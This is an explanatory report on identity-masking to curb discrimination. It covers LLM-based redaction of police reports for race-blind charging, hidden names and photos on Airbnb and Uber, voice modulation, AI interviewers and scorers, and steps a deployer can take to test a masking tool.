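Prosecutors in the pilot reversed themselves in 144 (35%) of the 416 cases with both decisions on record.

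| | Finally charged | Finally dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| First decision: charge | 187 | 95 |
| First decision: dismiss | 49 | 85 |

Prosecutors favoured charges in 68% of cases when they read the redacted report, but brought them in only 57%. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest that removing personal details may make prosecutors harsher. Prosecutors may also have expected the full file to contain more incriminating evidence than it did, or have chosen "probably charge" when unsure to avoid explaining a later switch to charging. The first explanation is the most worrying for supporters of masking, but the pilot's results don't show which of the three is correct.

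Yolo County built the software into its case management system in 2021, and the state law follows the county's procedure. The county handles 8,000 to 10,000 cases a year. Poggio reports that a study of the data found no statistically significant difference in charging by race, which District Attorney Jeff Reisig called great news. But this office, too, may have had no bias before it adopted the software.

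### How bc2 redacts a report

The 2019 system needed a new set of street names and patterns for each area, which was impractical in a state with about 600 law enforcement agencies. Its successor, bc2, relies on language models instead. It works in four steps:

1. A computer vision model turns the police report into plain text, even if the report is a poor scan or includes handwriting.
2. GPT-4.1 picks out the narrative passages and drops the form fields.
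3. GPT-4.1 redacts the narrative.
4. An automatic check compares the result with the original. If more than about 10% of the text outside the labels has changed, the software rejects the redaction and tries again.

The redacted narrative then goes to the prosecutor through the office's case management system. Poggio says the language model takes one to two minutes to do its work.

Suppose a police report says, "Officer Reyes saw Daniel Ortiz, a Hispanic man with black hair, leave the Safeway on Main Street with a black bag." The prosecutor would read something like "[Officer 1] saw [Suspect 1], a [Race 1] man with [Hair Color 1], leave [Store 1] on [Street 1] with a black bag." bc2 leaves in the bag's colour because it may be evidence. It also keeps a list of everyone it has already redacted so that labels stay consistent across long reports.

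In the example, the law doesn't require an office to hide the shop, the street or the man's hair colour, but bc2 removes locations, hair colour, hairstyle and eye colour because they can also suggest race.

Foreign-language text is harder to mask. The model's instructions are to translate it and label it as a translation, so "dos cervesas" becomes "two beers" with a label. The prosecutor can still tell from the label that someone used another language, which in California will often be Spanish.

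### How much of the required text it removes

To test bc2, Walia and colleagues collected 4,879 police reports from 42 states through public records requests. For the main test of redaction, they kept 1,067 reports with narratives of at least 250 words and no sign that an agency had already blacked anything out. A more capable model, GPT-5.5, then searched the redacted narratives for anything bc2 had missed. The table shows the share of narratives with at least one missed item.

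| | Name | Race or ethnicity | Physical description | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before redaction | 97.8% | 25.5% | 23.1% | 97.8% |
| 2019 system, without local customisation | 95.5% | 7.0% | 8.7% | 85.1% |
| bc2, original instructions | 11.1% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 21.6% |
| bc2, latest version | 2.1% | 0.2% | 1.1% | 3.8% |

Only about a quarter of the original narratives explicitly mention anyone's race or ethnicity, so deleting words such as "Black" and "Hispanic" would leave most of them unchanged. Nearly all of the narratives contain names and places.

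In the latest version, 3.3% of narratives still contained something from the three categories the law covers, and 6.7% contained something from the wider set bc2 targets. This measure is strict because one missed name in a 10,000-word narrative counts as a failure. Many misses were borderline, such as the name of a county or an interstate highway. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a general tool for removing personal information, missed at least one name in 66.6% of the same narratives.

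The researchers also used the validation to improve the software. With its original instructions, bc2 left at least one targeted item in 30.0% of narratives. For example, it sometimes missed police abbreviations such as "B/M" for a Black man. The researchers rewrote the instructions to fix such errors, but they measured the improvement on the same reports where they had found them. They acknowledge that this may make the final rate look too low.

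Walia and colleagues tested a tool they had developed themselves, bc2, but they published the code and the instructions, which lets others repeat the test. Their human check was limited to one reviewer, who read 103 documents, only 25 of which had narratives of 250 words or more. The researchers used these readings to correct for GPT-5.5's mistakes. An outside test on new California reports would be more convincing.

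### How well a model can still guess race

Readers may still be able to guess a suspect's race after every item on the list is removed, as the experiments with anonymised CVs found. Walia and colleagues tested this with 1,445 reports, each involving one arrested person whose race was on record. A language model, grok-4.3, rated how strongly each kind of clue in the narrative suggested that the person was or wasn't White. The clues included names, neighbourhoods, clothing, vehicles and ways of speaking. For each form of redaction, they then trained simple statistical models on these ratings, leaving out the clues that the redaction should remove.

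They calculated the AUC for telling non-White people from White people within each county, because prosecutors always know which county they work in.

| Information available to the model | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Full narrative | 0.821 | 0.722–0.866 |
| After the redaction that the law requires | 0.702 | 0.659–0.726 |
| After bc2's redaction | 0.627 | 0.579–0.664 |
| Basic facts only, such as the alleged offence | 0.529 | 0.501–0.587 |

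The last row is a floor, since a prosecutor can't decide on a case without knowing what the suspect is supposed to have done. Measured against that floor, the share of the remaining signal that bc2 removes beyond the legal minimum is

(0.702 − 0.627) / (0.702 − 0.529) = 0.075 / 0.173 ≈ 43%

Walia and colleagues give the figure as 43.1%, presumably from unrounded values. It sounds more impressive because it is a share of only the signal left after the legal minimum. Measured from the full narrative, the legal minimum removes about 41% of the avoidable signal and bc2 removes about 66%, so about a third remains even with bc2. The wide intervals make all these percentages uncertain.

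The researchers also calculated these AUCs as if the redaction were complete. They deleted whole categories of clue from their models instead of training the models on bc2's actual output, so the 0.627 doesn't reflect the names and places that bc2 misses. But the figure may be too high if grok-4.3 had access to suspects' names when it rated their clothing or cars, because the names may have influenced the ratings and made the surviving clues look more informative than they are.

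The test provides little evidence about Hispanic suspects, who are a large group in California. In the national sample, 54.7% of those arrested were White, 36.1% were Black, and everyone else made up 9.2%, so the task was mostly to tell White people from Black people.

Some clues to race remain because removing them would damage the evidence. Walia and colleagues think a victim's words in African-American Vernacular English should usually stay as they are, because the prosecutor needs to know what the victim said. Other clues matter less to the case. According to GovTech's *Shifting to ‘Race-Blind’ Prosecutions Can Hinge on County District Attorneys’ Technology*, Yolo County and the lab planned to explore redacting mentions of cultural events such as quinceañeras, which many Latin American families hold for a girl's fifteenth birthday.

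The researchers recommend that California add locations and more physical descriptions to its requirements. The data support this, although the change would also bring the law closer to what their own software already does.

### The first year in use

Of California's 58 counties, 29 reported using bc2 in early 2025 and 17 were using something else. Five said they weren't complying, and seven didn't reply. San Francisco, where the pilot took place, was among the five. Its district attorney told GovTech that she needed about $1.4 million a year for software and extra staff. The state has no penalty for offices that don't comply.

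The lab provides bc2 free of charge, while San Joaquin County is paying a private company $455,000 over five years. The San Bernardino County District Attorney built its own system after concluding that using an outside academic institution did not appear to comply with data-security law. Walia and colleagues say their software can run in Microsoft's government cloud and deletes all report data within four hours. Staff time is the other main cost. District attorneys who use bc2 told the lab informally that cases with blind charging take about 20% longer. In August 2026, the Commission on State Mandates ruled that counties and cities can reclaim their costs from the state.

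The 119,030 cases come from 17 offices that gave the researchers their figures. These offices referred 164,058 cases for blind review, so about 27% of referrals did not lead to a completed review. Los Angeles County accounts for more than half of the referrals. *Implementation of Race-Blind Charging* (Katz, 2025), a memo to the county's prosecutors, scheduled the launch for around the beginning of March. Prosecutors there completed 63% of their blind reviews, but the office did not explain why the rest were not completed.

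The other 16 offices completed 85%. The most common reason a prosecutor couldn't do a blind review of an eligible case was that they already knew something about it or had seen identifying information elsewhere. The offices recorded this about 3,700 times, compared with about 1,100 times for missed redactions. Better redaction software wouldn't have helped a prosecutor who had already seen the suspect's name.

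Walia and colleagues report that offices found incomplete redaction in 0.698% of the reports that bc2 processed. This figure is too low because the total appears to include the Los Angeles cases, even though that office didn't report its failures. Without Los Angeles, the rate is about 1.6%. Contra Costa and Monterey counties recorded 86% of these failures. San Luis Obispo recorded only two in 10,737 referrals, and no cases in which a prosecutor had prior knowledge. Prosecutors there are unlikely to be so much less informed than their colleagues elsewhere, so the offices probably use different standards for what to report.

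### A trial with no public results

These figures don't show whether masking changes who gets charged, but a randomised trial should provide much better evidence. *Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko, 2023) is the plan for that trial, registered before it began and last updated in December 2024. The trial covers about 49,000 cases at five prosecutors' offices. A computer assigns each case either to the usual procedure or to a redacted review followed by a full one. Four offices planned to split their cases evenly, while the largest planned to send only 10% to the usual procedure. This would give 34,380 cases with masking and 14,620 without.

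The main outcome is whether masking narrows the difference in charging rates between Black or Hispanic people and everyone else. The researchers also planned to measure whether it changes the overall charging rate and how much time it takes. They note that prosecutors may lose empathy for people whose names and neighbourhoods they can't see, and so charge more of them.

According to Arnold Ventures' *Could AI Help Make Prosecutors’ Decisions Race-Blind?*, an interview published by the trial's funder, the researchers hoped to recruit up to a dozen offices in California, Missouri and Washington. Poggio reports that Jackson County, Missouri, which includes Kansas City, joined in 2024.

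The plan's estimate of statistical power is optimistic. It gives the trial an 81.3% chance of detecting an effect if offices charge Black and Hispanic people 2.75 percentage points more often than White people and masking removes 90% of this gap. A 90% reduction would be surprising, because bc2 leaves some clues to race in the narrative and prosecutors see the full file before they make the final decision. A rough calculation from the same figures suggests that if masking removed half of the gap, the trial would have only about a one in three chance of detecting the effect. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues expected to gain some precision by adjusting for the prosecutor and the details of each case.

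The same prosecutors may also handle both masked and unmasked cases. If reviewing redacted cases makes them more careful about race in general, they will treat people more equally in the unmasked cases too, and the trial will understate the benefit of masking.

With the planned number of cases, the trial's confidence interval would extend roughly 1.7 points either side of the estimate. A finding of no effect would therefore rule out a large benefit, but not a reduction of about a point, which would still affect many people in a state the size of California.

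In September 2026, Walia and colleagues wrote that the trial had recently concluded and that its findings might complement or complicate their own. The trial's results did not appear to be public by early December 2026.

The law also creates evidence by requiring counties to collect data on both decisions, including the race of suspects whose outcome changed between them. These records would show if prosecutors often switched from "dismiss" to "charge" after learning that a suspect was Black but rarely did so for White suspects. This comparison is weaker than the trial because prosecutors also see new case evidence at the second step, and that evidence may differ between groups.

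### If prosecutors assume that every suspect is Black

Walia and colleagues worry that wherever a disadvantaged group dominates the cases, prosecutors who can't see race may assume that every suspect belongs to that group. They may then treat everyone as harshly as they used to treat that group.

Suppose 80% of the suspects in a county are Black and 20% are White. For cases of equal strength, prosecutors charge 60% of the Black suspects and 50% of the White suspects, or 58% overall. The table shows what might happen after masking.

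| What prosecutors assume after masking | Black suspects charged | White suspects charged | All suspects charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every suspect is Black | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Each suspect has an 80% chance of being Black | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| Every suspect is White | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The racial gap disappears in all three rows, but the effects on suspects differ greatly. In the first row, no Black suspect is better off, and prosecutors charge an extra tenth of the White suspects. Black suspects benefit substantially only in the last row. If a study reported only the gap, the three results would look equally successful.

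This is why the trial's secondary outcome, the overall charging rate, matters. According to the plan, the trial has about an 80% chance of detecting a 2.25-point change in that rate, which is slightly larger than the 2-point rise in the first row. The rate for White suspects alone would reveal the problem more clearly, since it rises by 10 points. In practice, some prosecutors would correct their assumption when they opened the full file. They might then drop the charges against some of the White suspects, which would restore part of the original gap.

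Nobody has tested whether prosecutors think this way. The San Francisco prosecutors favoured charges more often when they read redacted reports, which fits the concern and the other explanations for that difference equally well.

### Bias before the report arrives

Some public defenders doubt that blind charging can do much even if it works as intended. Brendon Woods, the chief public defender of Alameda County, told Poggio that the cases still come from overpoliced neighbourhoods where most residents are Black or brown. Masking the reports leaves that disparity in place. *Contagious Discrimination* (Lu and Mungan, 2026) sets out a theory of how bias in policing, charging and sentencing can interact even when court rules are race-blind.

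Poggio also reports that some public defenders want prosecutors to consider race as a mitigating factor, which is a form of contextual adjustment. A prosecutor might, for example, give less weight to past minor arrests if the suspect comes from a group that the police stop unusually often. California's procedure rules this out at the first step but not at the second, where the prosecutor would have to record the reason for such leniency.

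## Voices, photographs and AI interviewers

A prosecutor can finish reading a redacted police report before learning who is in it, but people who rent out a room, drive a passenger or interview a job applicant eventually see or hear the other person. In these cases, masking must either end partway through or change how someone looks or sounds while they are talking. The largest examples are on online platforms, which use a simple rule about when a name or photograph appears. This rule needs no AI.

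### Airbnb's hidden photographs

Since 2018, Airbnb hosts have seen a guest's profile photograph only after accepting the booking. Airbnb estimated in 2022 that this change had narrowed the gap in booking success between Black and white guests by less than half a percentage point, or about a fifth. It found no statistically significant effect on other groups. According to Tobin in *Airbnb anti-discrimination study finds bias persists in bookings*, Laura Murphy, who led a civil rights audit of Airbnb and still advises it, said the change had less effect than expected.

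One likely reason is that hosts could still see names. Airbnb's *What guest details Hosts can expect prior to booking* lists the guest's first name, languages, rating and reviews among the details a host sees before deciding. The economists Edelman, Luca and Svirsky found that Airbnb hosts discriminated against guests with distinctively African-American names. According to The Corvallis Advocate's *Airbnb Launches Oregon-Only Policy Change Following Lawsuit*, this was true of Black and white hosts, men and women, and both hosts who shared the home and those who lived elsewhere.

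Airbnb tracks the gap with its booking success rate, the share of attempted bookings that end in a confirmed reservation. It infers each guest's race from their first name and photograph. The figures for 2021 come from a random sample of 750,000 attempted bookings in the United States, and Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) adds figures for 2023.

| Perceived race of guest | Booking success, 2021 | Booking success, 2023 |
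|---|---|---|
| White | 94.1% | 96.2% |
| Latino or Hispanic | 93.4% | 95.8% |
| Asian | 93.4% | 95.7% |
| Black | 91.4% | 94.8% |

The gap between Black and white guests fell from 2.7 percentage points in 2021 to 1.4 in 2023. Hiding photographs can't explain the fall, because hosts had stopped seeing them well before 2021. Airbnb attributes the fall partly to wider access to instant booking and a more prominent display of unanswered requests, neither of which hides information about guests. The improvement looks smaller when measured by failed bookings. A Black guest's booking was 46% more likely to fail than a white guest's in 2021, and 37% more likely in 2023.

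These are the company's own figures, and they are a poor measure of how hosts treat guests. Most bookings are instant, but some hosts allow instant booking only for guests with a good record, and Black guests have fewer reviews. Assume that instant bookings always succeed, that hosts accept 85% of requests from everyone, and that requests make up 40% of white guests' bookings and 58% of Black guests' bookings. White guests would then succeed 94.0% of the time and Black guests 91.3%. This difference of 2.7 points equals the whole gap in 2021, but no host in the example treats anyone differently because of race, so masking identity could not reduce it. Averaging instant bookings with requests can also conceal discrimination. If requests made up 40% of bookings in both groups, an overall gap of 2.7 points would mean a gap of almost 7 points in the requests that hosts decide on.

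The booking success rate also covers only the period up to confirmation, which is when the photograph appears, so it can't be used to detect any hosts who now accept a guest, see the photograph and cancel.

### Initials in Oregon

Airbnb masks the identity of guests who live in Oregon more fully. In 2019 it settled a lawsuit with three African American women who alleged that it let hosts discriminate by showing them guests' full names and photographs. Michigan Public (2022) reported that, under a resulting rule, hosts would see only an Oregon guest's initials until the booking was complete. The rule was to last two years. It covers Oregon residents wherever they book, but not visitors to Oregon. Because every guest from Oregon appears under initials, the use of initials doesn't hint at a guest's race.

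Airbnb introduced the rule without knowing whether it would work, and a spokesperson gave that as the reason for limiting it to one state. The company could estimate the effect with a difference-in-differences analysis, comparing how the racial gap changed after the rule among guests from Oregon and among guests from elsewhere. The estimate would be imprecise because Oregon has few Black residents.

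Hosts were still seeing initials in May 2024, after the two years were over. Airbnb's *2024 update* (2024), published that December, doesn't mention the initials, and it was still the latest report on the company's website in May 2026. So Airbnb has tested hiding names on its platform but has published no result.

### Drivers who can cancel

Uber also hides a passenger's name until the driver accepts the ride. Before accepting, the driver sees the passenger's location and rating. In *Racial discrimination in transportation network companies*, Ge, Knittel and colleagues (2021) sent passengers on nearly 1,000 rides along set routes in Boston and varied their names at random. Uber drivers were about twice as likely to cancel when the passenger had a name used mainly by African Americans.

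Lyft showed drivers the passenger's name before they accepted a ride, and the name had no effect on cancellations, as Ge and colleagues had expected. A driver who objected to a name could let the request pass to someone else without the passenger knowing, so this result doesn't show that Lyft's drivers discriminated less than Uber's. The researchers also found that the extra cancellations on Uber did not measurably lengthen waits, so the harm in lost time was probably small.

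In an experiment in Washington, DC, in autumn 2018, Mejia and Parker varied riders' names and photographs on a ridesharing platform that had removed signs of race and gender from the initial request (*When Transparency Fails*, 2020). Drivers accepted requests from all groups at similar rates, but discriminated by race after accepting, when they could see the rider's photograph. They cancelled about 8% of rides for riders from underrepresented minorities and about 3% for white riders, according to a university press release, *Racial and LGBT bias persists in ridesharing drivers despite mitigation efforts* (2020). Mejia and Parker found no bias by gender, but drivers also cancelled more often when the rider's photograph had a rainbow filter showing support for LGBT rights.

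The racial gap narrowed at peak times, when fares are higher, but the gap for riders with the rainbow filter did not. A driver who cancels at a peak time gives up more money, but can also find another passenger more easily. The narrowing suggests that higher fares outweighed some drivers' racial bias.

This is the clearest evidence that masking can move discrimination to another stage, but it doesn't show how much moved and how much disappeared. Neither experiment measured how often drivers on the masked platform had refused minority passengers when they could see names from the start. Cancelling takes more effort than ignoring a request, and the platform can record who does it, so total discrimination may well have fallen. But a cancellation can be worse for the passenger than a refusal, because the search for a driver has to start again.

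Uber later tested what happened when drivers saw a passenger's name before accepting a ride. In the trial, described in *Using Information to Curb Racial Discrimination* (Knittel, MacKenzie and colleagues, 2024), a third of the drivers saw the name early, a third saw the passenger's rating in larger type, and a third kept the usual screen. The registry entry, *Using information to curb racial discrimination* (Knittel, 2024), lists 10,800 drivers in Boston, Los Angeles and Seattle in autumn 2018.

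Showing drivers the name earlier made little difference to cancellations. This is some evidence against the idea that hiding the name had only moved discrimination from accepting rides to cancelling them. If it had, drivers who saw the name at once should have refused the passengers they would otherwise have cancelled on later, and cancellations should have fallen towards the pattern on Lyft. Perhaps drivers accept too quickly to notice the name.

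Enlarging the passenger's rating on the screen had a much stronger effect. With the usual screen, drivers cancelled more often the more a name was associated with African Americans, and with the larger rating this bias disappeared. This points to statistical discrimination, in which drivers use the name to guess whether a passenger will be difficult, and rely on it less when a better guide is easy to see. A larger rating would give drivers who simply dislike Black passengers no reason to change. The result therefore also points to a remedy that gives decision-makers more information about the person instead of less.

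The trial has two weaknesses. First, the passengers were real customers using their own names, so the racial gap under any one screen might partly reflect other differences, such as where people wanted to be picked up. Comparing the screens avoids most of this problem, because the researchers assigned drivers to screens at random. Second, the researchers registered the trial six years after running it, so there is no earlier public plan to compare with the results. A platform that wants to copy the idea should first check its passenger ratings for racial bias, since earlier drivers may have marked Black passengers down.

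### Changing a voice

Orchestras can audition violinists behind a screen because the committee needs to hear only the violin. A screen would hide less in a spoken interview, because a candidate's voice carries clues to their identity along with their answers.

In 2016, interviewing.io tried to separate the two. Its users practise technical interviews with engineers from large technology companies. Men had been passing to the next round 1.4 times as often as women, and their average technical score was 3 out of 4, compared with 2.5 for women. The company ran 234 interviews in three versions. The first left the voice unaltered, the second processed it without changing the pitch, and the third also changed the pitch to swap the speaker's apparent sex. Without the second version, interviewers might have concluded that anyone who sounded processed was of the opposite sex.

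*We built voice modulation to mask gender in technical interviews* reports no significant effect on any score. If anything, men did slightly better when they sounded like women, and women slightly worse when they sounded like men.

The test was too small to show much. About a third of the interviewees were women, so there were roughly 26 in each version if the split was even. If half of them would normally pass, the 95% interval for the difference between two versions extends about 27 percentage points on either side of the estimate. A bias large enough to explain the whole gap between men and women could have gone unnoticed, though the company fairly argues that a staggering bias would have shown up. Participants had also agreed to try the new feature, and the company doesn't say whether interviewers believed the voices, which had a different pitch but kept the speaker's word choice and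 rhythm.

The company then looked for another explanation and found that women were about seven times as likely as men to leave the platform after a bad interview. When it excluded everyone who had left after one or two bad interviews, the performance gap vanished, which it took as a sign that bias was not the cause. But the exclusion removes more poor results for women than for men, so it would raise women's average whatever had caused those results.

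Call centres now use a related technology that changes a worker's accent during the call. Sanas, an American company, sells one such system. Accent conversion may make speech easier to follow as well as hide where the speaker is from, so a vendor's figures on satisfied callers are weak evidence about discrimination. To separate the two effects, a call centre would need to test a version that made speech clearer but kept the accent, which would serve the same purpose as interviewing.io's middle version.

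The software may spare workers abuse from callers, but it also makes them sound like someone else all day, and callers will blame them for any word it gets wrong. A caller helped by an Indian worker doesn't find out that the worker is Indian, and so has no reason to think better of the next Indian worker. Avatars that replace faces on video calls have the same drawback. Anonymized applications do too, but only until the interview, when the employer who invited Candidate 114 meets Elif Kaya.

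### Interviews conducted by AI

An AI interviewer could in principle mask an applicant's identity by talking to the applicant and passing on only the answers. The largest experiment on AI interviewers, reported in *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), instead compared them with human recruiters. It covered 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs that a recruitment firm was filling in the Philippines. A computer assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The agent, called Anna AI, disclosed at the start that it was an AI. It followed the same guide as the recruiters and could also ask follow-up questions.

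| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Interviews that covered enough of the required topics and opened and closed naturally | 39% | 42% |
| Surveyed applicants who reported gender discrimination | 5.98% | 3.30% |

The comparison of offers uses the 53,660 applications that the computer assigned directly to one kind of interviewer, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to be in it a month later. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the workers hired through AI interviews were no less productive. These gains came even though about 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and technical problems affected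 another 7% of interviews.

A human recruiter reviewed every conversation and decided whether to make an offer. Jabarian and Henkel randomised who asked the questions, but not whether the recruiter could tell the applicant's sex or background, so the experiment didn't test the effect of hiding either from the recruiter. Even a transcript alone would contain clues to identity, because applicants talk about their education, experience and career plans. If an AI interviewed Elif and sent the Cologne panel a transcript, the panel wouldn't hear an accent, but it might well read about her year of leave.

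The AI group differed from the human group in at least two ways that have nothing to do with hiding identity. The AI agent was more consistent and drew out more of the information that recruiters use. Recruiters in the AI group also judged interviews they hadn't conducted, while those in the human group judged only their own. A recruiter who has just spent time with an applicant may have come to like or dislike them. To separate these effects, the firm would have had to ask a second recruiter to judge some of the human-led interviews.

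Recruiters also gave AI-led interviews higher scores than human-led ones, mostly by rating applicants medium rather than low, but then relied less on the interview score and more on a standardised language test. This could reduce bias by leaving less room for a recruiter's impression of the applicant, but it would hurt any group that does worse on the test than on the job.

The drop in reported gender discrimination is the finding most relevant to masking. Chicago Booth, the business school where Jabarian works, presents it as a sign that the AI interviewers avoided some of the biases found in other studies. The drop is statistically significant (p = 0.02) and is good evidence that fewer applicants felt mistreated. An agent that keeps to a guide is less likely to remark on someone's plans for children. But the survey measured applicants' experience, and applicants seldom know why a recruiter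 turned them down. The higher offer rate is an average over all applicants, so it doesn't show whether the gap between men's and women's chances narrowed.

When applicants could choose, 78% picked the AI, and those who did had lower test scores on average. If an employer offered this choice, comparing the two groups' results would therefore make the AI interviews look worse than they are.

The recruitment firm had no part in the analysis, though Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to it after the study ended.

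### Recorded interviews and a score from AI

Many employers use a cheaper method, in which applicants record answers to set questions without an interviewer. For *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) advertised three kinds of technology job in the United States and randomly assigned the 3,296 applicants to a recorded interview, a live online interview or no interview. Half of those assigned to a recorded interview were told to record video, and the other half only audio.

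Recorded interviews lowered the share of applicants who continued by 45 percentage points, or about 53%, which implies that about 85% continued without an interview and 40% with a recorded one. Live interviews lowered the share by 17 points, although only 94 people were in that group. In a separate survey experiment, people expected more competition when the interview was recorded and thought recorded interviews were less fair.

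Women were 5.1 points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview. Based on the figures for the three jobs, about 44% of applicants were women, so a difference of that size would reduce their share to about 41% before anyone judged an answer. A trial that began with the completed interviews would not measure this loss. A masking mediator could also cause such a loss if it made applying more tiresome or made the process seem less fair. The anonymous forms in Gothenburg were also associated with fewer applicants.

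Professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool then each scored 1,019 of the interviews. The AI gave women and underrepresented racial minorities higher scores than the recruiters did, and gave men, White people and Asian people lower ones. Shortlists based on its scores had over 10 percentage points more women and over 7 points more minority candidates.

This shows the effect of replacing the evaluator, not of hiding identity from the same evaluator. Recruiters can still hear applicants in the recorded interviews and see their faces in the video ones. The random split between video and audio could help isolate the effect of seeing an applicant, but the main results combine the two formats.

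The difference in scores also doesn't prove that the recruiters were biased, since the AI might have favoured women and minorities. Avery and colleagues have some evidence that it didn't. They looked up applicants' careers on LinkedIn a year later and found that the AI's scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting who had a job and how senior it was. But the recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, depended too much on the first answer and bunched together, which would make them less accurate for applicants from any group. The AI could predict better overall and still score one group too high or too low. Applicants' later careers also depended on other employers, who may discriminate themselves.

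An employer can also keep human evaluators and give them an AI score. In earlier experiments on recruitment in technology, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci gave some evaluators a score for each applicant, which closed a rating gap that had disadvantaged women. As with Uber's larger passenger rating, group identity mattered less when evaluators had a clearer measure of the individual. If a product both hides names and supplies a score, any reduction in discrimination could come entirely from the score.

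### Agents that negotiate for people

An AI agent can also negotiate in a person's place, for example over a salary or the price of a car. A car seller may then never see the buyer's face, hear their voice or learn their name. This would stop the seller from quoting higher prices to women, if the agent did not reveal the buyer's gender in some other way.

But the person still has to tell the agent what they want. Imas, Lee and Misra studied negotiations between AI agents that followed instructions written by people, and found that the results still varied with the writers' traits. This can happen without any discrimination by the other side, because people write different instructions. Suppose two buyers would each pay up to €10,000 for the same car. One tells the agent to start at €7,000 and walk away if the seller won't lower the price, and the other asks it to be polite and reach a fair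 deal. The second buyer will probably pay more, and if women are more likely than men to write the second kind of instructions, women will pay more on average.

Masking the agent's identity would not close that gap, because the other side is responding to the offers. Having every user's agent follow the same default strategy might close it, but would ignore what some users want.

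## How a deployer should test a masking mediator

An employer can do most of the testing on invented or old files, before the mediator affects any applicant. The table lists the cheaper tests first because a bad result in one makes the later tests unnecessary. The employer should write down the limits for acceptable results before it sees any, since a disappointing figure is easy to excuse once it has paid for the software.

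| Step | What to do | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Show recruiters the same files with majority names, minority names and no names | Names make no difference, or they help the group that the mask should protect |
| 2 | Count the masked files in which a name or other target item survives | More files fail than the limit allows, or one group's files fail clearly more often |
| 3 | Ask people and models to guess each applicant's group | They guess almost as well from masked files as from unmasked ones |
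| 4 | Compare the content of each file before and after masking | The mediator loses or changes more qualifications for one group |
| 5 | Randomly assign real cases to masked or unmasked review | Masking lowers the protected group's chances relative to everyone else's |
| 6 | Follow cases to the final outcome and log decisions that change after unmasking | The gap in final outcomes widens, or the reversals fall mainly on one group |
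| 7 | Measure the quality of decisions and the effects on other groups | Decisions get clearly worse, or another disadvantaged group loses out |

### What recruiters do with names

The effect of masking depends on how recruiters already use names. The employer can test this as the Australian trial did, by showing reviewers the same CVs with different names and with no names.

The version without names shows who would gain or lose from masking. Suppose recruiters at the Cologne firm can invite as many people as they like, and they shortlist the same set of CVs 50% of the time under German names and 40% under Turkish ones. If they shortlist the nameless copies 48% of the time, masking should raise the chances of applicants with Turkish names by 8 percentage points. If that rate is only 41%, masking would close the gap mostly by lowering the chances of applicants with German names.

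The invented CVs need to be checked before the test, because bias can't show up if everyone agrees on the shortlist. In the plan for the Australian trial, Hiscox had about 30 colleagues read the CVs to check that they were similar in quality and that no five candidates were the obvious choice.

Identical CVs can't reveal the kind of allowance French recruiters seem to have made for career gaps. The employer could put a gap in half of the CVs and see whether recruiters forgive it more readily under a Turkish name. It could also ask recruiters to reread old applications, which have real weaknesses, with names shown on only some of them. If a model does the scoring, it should have the option of a tie, because the models tested by Chen and Xiao looked severely biased when forced to choose.

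A test that finds no bias is a reason to stop only if it was large enough to find a bias worth removing.

### Counting what the mask misses

The share of files with at least one missed name is a more useful measure than the share of names removed, because one surviving name is enough to identify an applicant. A language model can check thousands of files, but it may overlook the same things as the model that did the masking. For bc2, Walia and colleagues therefore used a different model and corrected its results with human labels.

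The correction is simple arithmetic. Suppose the checker reads 1,000 masked CVs and flags 80. A person then rereads 50 of the flagged CVs and finds a real leak in 30, and rereads 100 of the other 920 and finds a leak in 2. The estimated number of CVs with a leak is

80 × (30 / 50) + 920 × (2 / 100) = 48 + 18.4 ≈ 66

So about 6.6% of the CVs leak, compared with the 8% that the checker flagged. The 95% interval runs from roughly 4% to 9%, and most of that uncertainty comes from the files the checker passed. The employer should therefore have people read many of the passed files as well as the flagged ones. A small employer can skip the model and read 100 files by hand, but even if it finds no leaks, the true rate could be as high as 3%.

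The employer should also calculate the rate for each group. A mediator may recognise Müller as a surname more reliably than a Turkish name it has rarely encountered. If Turkish names survive in 6% of files and German names in 1%, the mask fails most often for the people it should protect, and a lone Turkish name stands out among candidates identified only by number.

No general standard sets an acceptable failure rate, but an employer that uses a standard form should be able to achieve a lower rate than bc2 does on long police narratives.

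### Guessing the group from what is left

A recruiter filling a nursing post will guess that most applicants are women, whatever the mediator does. The employer should therefore compare guesses from three versions of each file: the original, the masked file and a version with only the facts that the recruiter must know. Only what the masked file reveals beyond that minimum counts against the mediator. Calculating the AUC separately for each vacancy also makes sense, because recruiters choose between people who applied for the same job. If vacancies are pooled, a model could score well just by predicting that nursing applicants are women and plumbing applicants are men.

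Testing the guesser on the original files shows how well it works when nothing is masked. Walia and colleagues trained one classifier on a numerical summary of unredacted police narratives, and it reached an AUC of only 0.673, while a method based on a language model's ratings of individual clues reached 0.821. If they had tested the weaker classifier only on redacted text, they could have mistaken a low score for good masking. They also found that most language models tended not to give strong judgments about anyone's race. If a model gives no guess, an employer can't use it to assess what a recruiter could work out.

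Human guessers are necessary because recruiters have local knowledge that a model may lack. Someone who grew up in Cologne, for example, may know which football club or secondary school has mostly Turkish members or pupils. Walia and colleagues did not test people, and they say that experienced prosecutors could be better or worse than a model at inferring race from a redacted report. The guessers should be recruiters, but not those who will later take part in the trial, since the exercise would teach them to look for clues. They should give a probability instead of a yes or no, so that the employer can tell a hunch from near-certainty.

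This step can rule out a mediator that hides almost nothing, but it doesn't show whether recruiters act on the clues that remain. The nameless CVs in the first step give a better indication of that. If otherwise identical CVs do worse when they list Turkish as a language, recruiters are reacting to the clue or to something else they associate with it.

### What the mediator loses or changes

Masking can also damage a file. A redactor has to work out, for example, whether "Will" is a name or a verb. German makes this harder because Koch is a common surname and also means "cook", so a mediator could delete an applicant's occupation by mistake.

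Some errors affect one group more than others. If a mediator deletes "Istanbul Technical University" as a clue to origin but leaves "University of Cologne", applicants with foreign degrees lose a qualification while others keep theirs. A mediator that works from speech may transcribe some accents badly. Walia and colleagues cite earlier audits of commercial speech recognition that found large disparities for Black speakers.

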